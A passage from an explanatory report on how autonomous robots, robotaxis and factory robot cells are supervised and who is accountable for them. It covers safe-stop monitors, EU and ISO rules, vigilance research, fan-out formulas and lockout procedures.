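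Whether a humanoid robot can stop safely also depends on when somebody presses the stop button. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) study a robot that switches to a fallback program when someone triggers the stop. The program tries to bring the robot to a minimal risk condition, here a stable stance with both feet on the ground. For each state *x* of the robot, such as halfway through a step with one foot in the air, the researchers define *V*(*x*) as the probability that the program will reach this stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint that bends too far.

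Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a machine with so many joints. Sun and colleagues instead ran the fallback program from many simulated states, recorded which runs succeeded, and trained a neural network to estimate *V* from the results. They then used it on a real humanoid. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, say 0.95, the robot stops by itself while it can still do so safely. A higher threshold is safer but interrupts the work more often. Whoever chooses the threshold should be able to defend it after an accident.

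A humanoid cannot always stop upright. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), forcing one to stay on its feet during a fast run or a sharp turn can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. The paper's system therefore chooses between a stop and a fall. In simulation it brought the robot to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states not used in its training, and failed in about 6,500. Many of the starting states may have been harder than anything a factory robot would meet, so the result does not predict how often one would fall. Even so, it is far from a rate of one dangerous failure in 200 million hours. The German manufacturer Neura Robotics has a similar plan for its 80-kilogram humanoid. Its founder told Mint that the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself.

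No human could take over a humanoid robot's balancing. New Chinese national standards for humanoids, due to take effect on 1 April 2027, require a robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily (北京日报), 2026). They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, a wheeled robot with the same brakes as the meal robot would travel about 1.1 metres before stopping if the remote supervisor had to stop it, and about 0.1 metres if the sensor did.

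ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. By June 2026 it had a committee draft, which ISO members comment on and which can still change a good deal. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *“휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다”* (2026).

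Until then, manufacturers have no dedicated ISO standard for showing that a humanoid stops safely. The draft also covers only workplaces that prohibit or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid that greets customers in a shop.

A supervisor has less control over a humanoid than over a wheeled robot. When she presses stop on a wheeled robot, the brakes work in much the same way every time. On a humanoid, the same button triggers software that has to find a way for the robot to stand still safely, and she cannot know whether the robot is in the middle of a stride. She can answer for pressing the button in time, but the manufacturer is responsible for what the robot does next.

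### What the AI Act adds

The EU also has a general rule on human oversight in its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design such a system so that humans can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

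- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine tells them
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 covers the supervisor's understanding more than the Machinery Regulation does. The Regulation concentrates on what she can see and which buttons she has. Article 14's reference to a safe state also suits humanoids, since a robot that has halted while lying on top of a patient is not in a safe state.

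However, the Act will mostly not apply to robots directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, places AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine under the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation reflecting the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, the supervisory function applies without them.

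The new requirements will cover AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, if it also meets the AI Act's other tests for high-risk systems. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects humans. AI that just finds a quicker route for the meal robot would probably not be covered, because the amending law excludes systems that only improve performance or efficiency.

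Article 14 still applies directly to some robots. From 2 December 2027 it covers AI that is high-risk because of its use, such as remote biometric identification. If a security robot identified passers-by from their faces, two competent people would normally have to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. From 2 August 2028 it should also cover high-risk AI in products that remain under the Act, such as medical devices, including surgical robots.

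The Commission will have to reconcile the two sets of rules. Article 14 lets a human override the AI's output, whereas section 3.3 keeps the robot's safety functions running whatever the supervisor orders. Suppose the meal robot mistakes a curtain for a patient and refuses to move. A supervisor who can see the curtain might reasonably want to overrule the robot, but so might a supervisor who has missed a patient behind the curtain because her picture is two seconds old. It would be safer to let the supervisor override the robot's decisions to move but not its decisions to stop, and to send a porter to move the curtain.

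### Can people keep watching?

Both laws rely on a human who notices an alert or an odd movement and responds well. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth reported the best-known experiment in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour, although the jumps were no harder to see.

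Mackworth's subjects had nothing else to do, but a robot's supervisor often has other work, and the machine she is watching is nearly always right. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested conditions closer to hers in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their 40 volunteers used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed.

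People caught 82% of the automatic system's misses when its reliability changed every ten minutes, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant, apparently because they had stopped checking. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the misses. This suggests that the hospital should not ask its supervisor to answer the telephone while watching the robots. It also suggests caution about adding more robots, since each one takes attention away from the others.

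In a review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, making a supervisor aware of automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, will achieve little by itself, so designers would do better to make the robot's mistakes easier to see.

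Even a supervisor who notices the alert needs time to work out what is going on. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading.

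People take over from automated driving faster when they have less time, but they do it less well. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave some drivers seven seconds' warning of an obstacle and others five. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and glanced in their mirrors less often.

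If the hospital's supervisor takes 6 seconds instead of 1.5, the meal robot travels more than 10 metres before it stops. She may well be slower than a driver, because she is not in the corridor and may first have to find out which robot needs attention. But unlike a car on a motorway, a robot in a corridor can safely stop and wait. If it stops before sending the alert, it hardly matters whether she takes 2 seconds or 20, unless it is blocking a fire door. Slow takeover is dangerous mainly when the robot keeps moving because it has not detected a problem.

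Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation keeps producing this situation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they consider humans unreliable, but they leave operators to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore face rare and difficult cases after hours in which nothing happened. They also get less practice than before, so their skills fade while the remaining work demands more of them. Bainbridge knew of Mackworth's results and pointed out that designers respond to them by adding automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails.

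She also warned that a good control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. When the system can no longer compensate, a person has to take over a problem that is already out of control. A meal robot might steer slightly left for weeks to make up for a worn wheel, and alert nobody until the wheel jams beside a patient's bed.

Bainbridge wrote about factories and power stations, where operators often had minutes to respond. Some arrived at the control room well before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The meal robot's supervisor has much less time, which makes the problem worse, although her robot is simpler and easier to stop.

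She wanted automated systems to fail in obvious ways, and operators to practise on simulators the faults they would rarely see at work. She thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators had the least practice. The hospital could follow this advice cheaply by covering one of the robot's sensors in an empty corridor, without warning the supervisor, and timing how long the supervisor takes to notice. If she usually takes ten seconds, the hospital should not rely on her to prevent anything that can happen in five seconds.

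## How many robots can one person answer for?

The hospital cannot work out how many robots to give a supervisor by timing her with only one. Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can control at once "fan-out", and have been trying to calculate it for more than twenty years. Most of their work measures how many robots a person can keep busy. Keeping a robot busy is easier than answering for what it does, so these figures are best treated as upper limits.

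### The fan-out equation

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, built a formula from two quantities. Activity time (AT) is how long a robot works usefully after a command, until it stops making progress or somebody gives it a new one. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person spends on the robot each time. Fan-out (FO) is then:

FO = AT ÷ IT

Suppose a robot works for ten minutes after each command, and each command takes two minutes to work out and give. In ten minutes, one person can give commands to five different robots before the first needs another. She can therefore keep five robots working (10 ÷ 2).

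Olsen and Wood compared a car with a manufacturing robot. A driver steers for almost the whole time the car is moving, so one person can drive about one car. A manufacturing robot may take a day to set up and then run for days or months. If it runs for 60 days, dividing the running time by the setup time gives a fan-out of 60, which means one person could operate about 60 such robots.

Interaction time includes the time a person needs to check all the robots and choose the one that needs her most, remember what it was doing, work out what is wrong, and tell it what to do. Olsen and Wood expected choosing a robot and remembering its task to take longer as the number of robots grows. A supervisor with ten robots might need three minutes for a problem that took her two when she had five, so adding robots lowers the number she can handle.

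Most of the interaction happens in the person's head, so they could not time it directly. They tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula was right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same interaction time for every type of robot.

Olsen and Wood compared three types of robot. The simplest stopped at the first obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and the third planned a route around whatever lay within range of its sensors. Some students in the first trials sat through the session and collected their money, so Olsen and Wood switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people took part, with 18 robots available to each. In a maze with many obstacles, each person kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners. With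 fewer obstacles, the average for the planners rose to 9.1. The computed interaction time did not differ significantly among the three types in either maze.

The formula did worse when a single robot took up most of the person's attention. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, the computed interaction time rose by about a quarter for the two cleverer types of robot but by 46% for the simplest. People with the simplest robots had largely stopped planning and were just issuing orders. When Olsen and Wood made these robots three times as fast, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

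The bigger problem for accountability is that a robot counted as active if it was moving, and the simulated robots never crashed. The Starship robot at Tempe would have counted as active while it was reversing into Trudy Perez.

### How long can a person ignore a robot?

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, looked at how well a robot performs, and not just whether it is active. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its expected performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long she needs to bring it back to its best. Together these two times make up the robot's neglect tolerance, and they give a slightly different formula:

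FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

The extra one is the robot that she is dealing with while the others work.

The threshold makes this version more useful to a deployer. The hospital could decide that a robot performs acceptably only if it keeps its distance from patients, and then measure how long it does so unattended. A stricter threshold means a shorter neglect time and fewer robots per person. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. A robot that can work unattended for half an hour in an empty corridor at night may last only five minutes during visiting hours, so the same supervisor can handle fewer robots then.

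A mixed fleet also needs a check that no robot will run out of neglect time while the supervisor deals with the others. If a cleaning robot takes ten minutes to restart and a meal robot goes wrong after five minutes alone, one person cannot look after even those two.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested 12 people with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots fetched objects from a maze, and for each object the person had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a robot's video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside.

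The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. But people lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. A manager who counted only the objects would have chosen a larger team. People also got worse at choosing which robot to deal with next as the teams grew.

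The two researchers then checked four published methods of predicting fan-out, including the neglect-time formula and Olsen and Wood's measure of the average number of active robots. None consistently predicted the observed range of four to six. One method counted the time robots spend waiting for attention along with the interaction time. This made the predictions steadier, but they were too low.

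More recent work finds that the two most common models overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and people's actual fan-out falls further below it as their estimates get worse. If a meal robot can manage for 30 minutes but its supervisor checks it every 10 because she doesn't trust it, she can look after far fewer robots than the formula suggests. Her caution may be reasonable, though. If she left the robot alone for an hour, it could spend half that time needing help.

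Researchers still use the theory as a starting point. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to calculate a theoretically optimal fleet size and then tested people with 5, 10 and 15 drones.

### Why fifteen robots are too many

Suppose that each of the hospital's meal robots calls for help every 30 minutes on average and that each call takes the supervisor two minutes. Her fan-out is 30 ÷ 2 = 15. With 15 robots, she would get 15 calls in half an hour, which would fill all 30 minutes. She could keep up only if the calls arrived exactly two minutes apart, and she would have no time to look at a robot that had not called.

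Real calls arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, they come at random, their lengths vary randomly around the two-minute average, and she answers them in order. If ρ is the share of her time that calls take up, the average wait before she starts on a call is:

wait = 2 minutes × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

With five robots, calls take up a third of one person's time and the average wait is 1 minute. With ten, calls take up two thirds of that person's time and the average wait is 4 minutes. With 14, the average wait is 28 minutes, and with 15 the queue grows without limit.

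This model overestimates the wait for a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting does not call again. Correcting for this lowers the average wait with ten robots to about two minutes. But the wait still grows faster than the fleet, and the hospital would be wise to stop well short of 15 robots.

The average also depends on the robots calling independently. If the hospital's wireless network fails briefly, all ten robots may stop and call at once. The supervisor takes the first call immediately, the second robot waits 2 minutes and the tenth waits 18. The average wait for the ten is 9 minutes, even if no other calls arrive. With a second supervisor, the last two robots would still wait 8 minutes.

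A manager could easily overlook this. Ten robots working a twelve-hour day make about 240 calls, so ten slow answers would raise the daily average only from 4 minutes to about 4.2, even though a robot might have blocked a fire exit for a quarter of an hour. A fire alarm or a faulty software update could have the same effect, and the supervisor would probably be busy with other things at the time.

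Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some of them asked a remote human to confirm. In a blog post that month, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer, a delay that staffing for an ordinary Saturday would not have prevented.

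The hospital can reduce the danger by making sure that its robots wait somewhere harmless and don't all need a human after a brief loss of signal. It should also work out how many robots one person can restart in an emergency, which may be fewer than she can handle on a normal day.

### One person and a hundred robots

In some experiments, one person has supervised many more robots. In the best known, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded trials of robot swarms at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In the final exercise, one commander at a time supervised more than 100 drones and ground vehicles.

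The commander used a virtual-reality interface to choose a "play", roughly as a quarterback does in American football, and she could then make small adjustments, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The vehicles navigated on their own, so in terms of the formula, one short interaction set many robots working at once.

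Adams and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the commanders' workload. IEEE Spectrum reported that in one demanding experiment lasting several days, commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time. The longest unbroken period of overload in one part of a mission was 3 minutes 35 seconds, and the commanders completed their missions.

Three per cent of an eight-hour shift is about 14 minutes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens in those minutes. People probably become overloaded when several things are going wrong, which is when they are most needed. A swarm can also complete its mission with a few vehicles stuck, whereas one stuck robot in a hospital may be blocking a patient's way out.

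Delivery drones are a closer comparison, because companies fly them over the public every day. US rules let a pilot fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026), so companies have a strong interest in showing that one person can handle more. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), Adams, Sanchez and colleagues worked with the drone company Wing to test pilots on its delivery simulator. In hour-long trials, each pilot was responsible for either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in flight over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Workload did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes and generally stayed within the normal range.

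The pilots spent much of their time monitoring the airspace around the drones. They had to spot crewed aircraft on a traffic display, decide whether to respond, and pause operations in bad weather. They looked at that display more than at Wing's display of its own drones. Tripling the number of drones does not triple the amount of crewed air traffic or bad weather, so it isn't surprising that the pilots' workload hardly changed.

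The study by Adams and colleagues shows that one person can supervise the airspace around 100 drones if the drones themselves don't need attention. Their conclusion that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance goes too far. The planned surprises were crewed aircraft and bad weather, so the study did not test whether a pilot with 100 drones would notice a faulty one. It also had data from only six pilots, all of whom flew the largest fleet in their second session, after an hour of practice.

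*Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet over a city. According to its abstract, the number of drones had a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands seemed to matter more. Talking to people may be one of those demands. DroneLife reported that a group working with NASA found communication affected workload more than the number of drones did. The Wing pilots did not have to talk to ground staff during the trials, although they normally do.

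Where the work needs more judgement, researchers report success with much smaller numbers. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots can supervise four aircraft "even in complex situations". Four may not be the maximum, but it is far below 100. A ratio from one job is therefore a poor guide to another unless both jobs demand the same things of the person. The hospital meal robots' supervisor, for example, would have to deal with nurses, visitors and patients who want to know why a robot has stopped outside their door.

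### Robotaxis that call for help

Robotaxi companies already run large fleets with few remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop or run self-driving vehicles about their use of remote assistance, in which a distant human advises a vehicle that keeps control of its own movement. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how this works for Aurora's driverless trucks. A truck contacts a specialist when it meets something odd, such as an unusual road closure, and follows the specialist's advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

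Waymo replied, in the same collection of letters, that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a software recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 Waymo vehicles, which is consistent with that fleet size. Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 vehicles per agent, but Waymo treats its own ratio as confidential.

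Not all of those vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo also said its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, which comes to about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, there are about 17 moving cars per agent.

However, no agent is assigned 17 particular cars. A car's request goes to any free agent with the right training, who usually deals with it in seconds and is then available for another. This is efficient, because a car waits only when every suitable agent is busy. But no agent stays with a car for the whole trip, so if it makes three odd decisions in ten minutes, three different agents may each see one of them. Waymo logs every interaction, so somebody could connect the three decisions afterwards.

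Tesla's remote operators can drive a stopped car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. An operator has a fan-out of one while doing this. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. The hospital could similarly send some robots back to their chargers whenever three calls are waiting.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need human help. Without that rate, nobody outside a company can tell how much spare time its staff have. For example, if each Waymo request took an agent 20 seconds, 43 cars each calling once every 14 minutes would keep one agent fully occupied. The cars may call far less often. Waymo says they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers,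 but it has not published the numbers.

The report also found that the average one-way signal delay between vehicle and human ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey's office considers this a serious risk and points out that no federal standard limits the delay. It would be a serious risk if the person were steering a moving car, but it matters less when she is answering a question, because she takes several seconds to read and reply, and the vehicle controls its own brakes in the meantime. A shortage of agents could add minutes to the wait for an answer.

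### The wrong answer about the school bus

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

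An agent answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating.

The companies' assurance probably holds for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But this car had asked because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer it got. The car had already been right to stop, and the human's answer made matters worse.

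Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. The first question is natural because about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, but the NTSB says this one was in Novi, Michigan. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car moved off. The NTSB has not said that the agent was overworked, but Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage quick answers.

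A lower ratio might not have prevented this mistake, because a person responsible for only one car can also misread a picture. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. It could also have the car wait whenever the agent's answer conflicts with its sensor data. Both would cause delays, and the first would need more staff.

### Answering calls and watching

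An agent who only answers calls will not see a fault that the car hasn't detected. Waymo says in its letter that its agents do not monitor cars to decide when to intervene. Before the December recall, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB attributes reports of such incidents to the Austin school district, so people outside the company appear to have noticed at least some of the faults. Adding more agents to wait for calls would not have changed that. The NTSB later began investigating another passing, which happened on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

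"One person per 43 vehicles" can mean that the person answers calls from the vehicles or that she watches them, which are very different jobs. Someone who answers calls can serve a large fleet if the calls are short and rare, but she relies on each vehicle to detect its own problems. Someone who watches can notice problems a vehicle has missed, but only while looking at it. In the Tempe lawsuit, it will matter whether the remote employee was watching the robot or waiting for it to call, and how many other robots the employee was responsible for at the time.

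Early pavement robots needed much closer attention than Waymo's cars do. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia guided Kiwibot's delivery robots around Berkeley, California, by sending each one instructions every five to ten seconds. One worker could handle up to three robots, which fits the fan-out formula if each instruction took two or three seconds. Later delivery robots steer themselves most of the way, which should reduce the number of instructions they need but does not shorten the time a person takes to check a screen.

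The two jobs also tire people in different ways. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility, another self-driving company, gives its staff ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's schedule may suit people who deal with occasional calls, but it would be a poor one for people who have to watch continuously, since attention starts to fade within half an hour.

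Crandall's formula gives a rough limit on how many robots one supervisor can watch if the hospital sets its threshold by safety. Suppose the hospital wants her to notice within 30 seconds that a robot is pushing against someone, and she needs six seconds to look at each robot properly. The neglect time is 30 seconds and the interaction time is six, so she can watch 30 ÷ 6 + 1 = 6 robots. That is less than half of the 15 she could supposedly handle by answering calls, and it assumes that she never looks away.

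But she cannot both watch six robots and answer their calls. Each call takes two minutes, during which the other five robots go unwatched for four times as long as the hospital allows. If each of the six robots calls every half hour, that would happen about 12 times an hour. The hospital could give the calls to a second person, or fit the robots with contact sensors that stop them at once and accept that the supervisor will learn of a collision only afterward.

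## How is responsibility assigned in a factory, and does it hold when someone is hurt?

A factory can avoid most of the hospital's problem by keeping people away from the robot. If nobody can reach a welding arm while it moves, nobody needs to watch it for collisions, so one worker can look after several arms. The people responsible for the arm do most of their work before it starts, when they decide on its fence, its sensors and the rules for going inside, which somebody will eventually have to do.

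### Who owes what in a welding cell

Suppose a company that makes car seats wants a robot to weld the frames. It buys an arm from a manufacturer and hires an integrator, who adds a welding torch, a turntable, a fence with a gate, and a light curtain across the opening where an operator loads the frames. The operator puts a frame on the turntable, steps back and presses a button, and the turntable carries the frame to the arm. When something jams, a maintenance worker opens the gate and goes in.

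ISO 10218 is the main international standard for such installations, and ISO revised it in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 sets requirements for the arm, and Part 2 for the finished installation. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the working group and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, explains the new edition in *Warning! Explicit Content*.

The manufacturer must give the arm working safety functions, which are the parts of the control system that protect people, for instance by limiting the arm's speed or stopping it at the edge of its permitted area. The 2011 edition required only a few of them, and the new one requires more than 20. It also adds requirements for cybersecurity, since an intruder could make the arm dangerous by raising its speed limit over a network.

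But the manufacturer doesn't know whether the arm will hold a welding torch or a tray of biscuits. Part 2 therefore covers the "robot application", which includes the tool, the workpiece, the program and the intended use. The application and its safeguards together form a "robot cell". The integrator has to work out how every task in the cell, including clearing jams, could hurt somebody. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), recommends that the employer and the workers take part in this risk assessment, which is sensible because they know what people really do when a turntable jams.

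Many companies buy the parts and put the robot cell together themselves. Part 2 applies to them because its requirements cover the work of integration, whoever does it. Nelson Shea warns that these companies may think otherwise.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation divides the work in a similar way and is binding. An arm without a tool cannot perform any specific application, so it normally counts as "partly completed machinery". The finished cell is a machine, and the integrator who sells it under its own name is legally its manufacturer. A seat company that builds a cell for its own use is a manufacturer too. The manufacturer must keep a technical file with the risk assessment, the protective measures, the remaining risks and the test results. A national authority can also demand the source code of the safety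 software if it needs the code to check that the machine complies.

These duties can move to the seat company later. For example, the company might speed up the turntable so much that a loose frame could fly over the fence. Under the Regulation, this is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one, and it requires either a new guard or protective device that involves changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A digital change can qualify, but an update the manufacturer planned, like the one at the hospital, does not, so the duty stays with the manufacturer.

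American workplace law concentrates on the employer. OSHA has no regulation written specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and on the employer's duty to remove recognised hazards. It normally cannot penalise a manufacturer for selling a dangerous robot arm to a factory, so the manufacturer's main legal risk is a lawsuit.

OSHA's manual advises the employer to write the relevant safety standard into the integrator's contract and check that the cell complies before starting it up. The employer then has to keep it that way. One of the periodic checks is how quickly the arm stops. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second, so the light curtain must be at least this far from the danger:

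distance = 1.6 metres per second × stopping time

A light curtain must be far enough from a robot arm that the arm stops before a person can reach it, with an allowance for an outstretched hand. If the whole system takes 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, the minimum distance is 0.8 metres. If the brakes wear until stopping takes 0.7 seconds, the minimum rises to about 1.1 metres, and a curtain installed at the original distance is now too close. The integrator has left by then, so only the employer can discover the problem.

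ISO 10218 provides little guidance on using a robot cell, because ISO's robot standards do not set requirements for users. Experts in the United States and Canada therefore wrote a third part for the American version of the standard, as Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains. It covers the use of robot cells and was approved in October 2025, according to The Robot Report. Employers elsewhere have to consult national workplace law.

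The operator has the least responsibility. She has to use the robot cell as her employer trained her to, stay out of it while it runs, and report faults. Maintenance workers have a harder job, because the fence and the light curtain do not protect someone who is already inside the cell.

### A lock with a name on it

The maintenance worker's main protection is lockout, which means cutting the power and physically locking the switch before she goes in. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* makes it a legal requirement in most American workplaces. In the welding cell it would go roughly like this:

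1. She tells the operator that she is taking the cell out of service, and shuts it down in the normal way.
2. She opens the main electrical switch, closes the compressed-air valve and puts a lock on each.
3. She releases any stored energy, for instance by venting the air that remains in the pipes and propping up an arm that could drop.
4. She checks that the cell really is dead, usually by trying to start it.
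5. When she has finished, she checks that the cell is in order, takes off her locks and tells the operator.

Each lock must show who put it on. The employer must make sure that only that person removes it, according to *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, a guide from the Teamsters, an American trade union. If three people enter the cell, each adds a lock, and the cell cannot start until all three have come out.

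Lockout meets the three conditions of accountability unusually well. The name of the person in charge is on the switch. She doesn't have to detect a sudden movement or react to it, because the arm cannot move. Lockout also gives control of the machine to the person the machine would hurt. A supervisor with a stop button cannot protect her as well, however attentive he is. A button only sends a signal to the control circuit, and the circuit may fail or a colleague may reset it. OSHA excludes push buttons from its definition of energy-isolating devices.

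The employer must write the procedure, supply the locks and train the staff. At least once a year, a qualified employee who does not use that procedure must check how well people follow it, and the employer must record the date and the names of those involved. If the maintenance worker gets hurt, investigators can ask for the documents the company should have written before the accident.

The lockout rule's weak point is its exception for minor servicing. Workers do not have to lock out a machine for small jobs during production that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, if other measures protect them effectively. Clearing a jam can look like such a job. If the turntable jams six times a shift and a full lockout takes five minutes, following the rule takes half an hour. A manager who sets a production target without allowing for that time is in effect asking people to skip the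 lockout. OSHA's manual lists time pressure as a source of danger, along with familiarity, which leads experienced workers to put themselves in hazardous positions.

Some jobs also need the power on. For example, a programmer may have to stand next to the arm to teach it a new path. The manual recommends a top speed of 250 millimetres per second for this work, and the arm moves only while the programmer holds an enabling switch on a control she carries. If she takes half a second to let go, the arm travels about 12 centimetres at that speed before it begins to brake.

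### A fence or a sensor

The seat company may also buy driverless carts to bring frames to the cell. Section 3.3.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out two ways to protect people from autonomous mobile machines like these. A cart can work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. It may need both, depending on the risk assessment.

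The choice between enclosure and detection affects who has to do the work. If the cart manufacturer relies on enclosure, it depends on the seat company to build the fence and keep the gate shut, because it cannot fence off the company's factory itself. The manufacturer must describe the cart's intended routes, working areas and danger zones in the instructions, so the company knows what to enclose. If the manufacturer relies on detection, it keeps most of the burden, because the sensors come with the cart. The seat company still must not stop the sensors from working, for instance by stacking boxes at a corner so that they cannot detect someone coming.

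Section 3.3.3 does not specify how reliably the sensors must detect people, or from how far away. Many carts use a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane near the floor. It will detect a standing worker's ankles but may miss someone leaning into the cart's path from a raised platform. That is a good reason to require a fence as well wherever the cart is heavy or fast. The hospital cannot fence off its corridors, because patients need to use them.

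### Why a closed site makes accountability clearer

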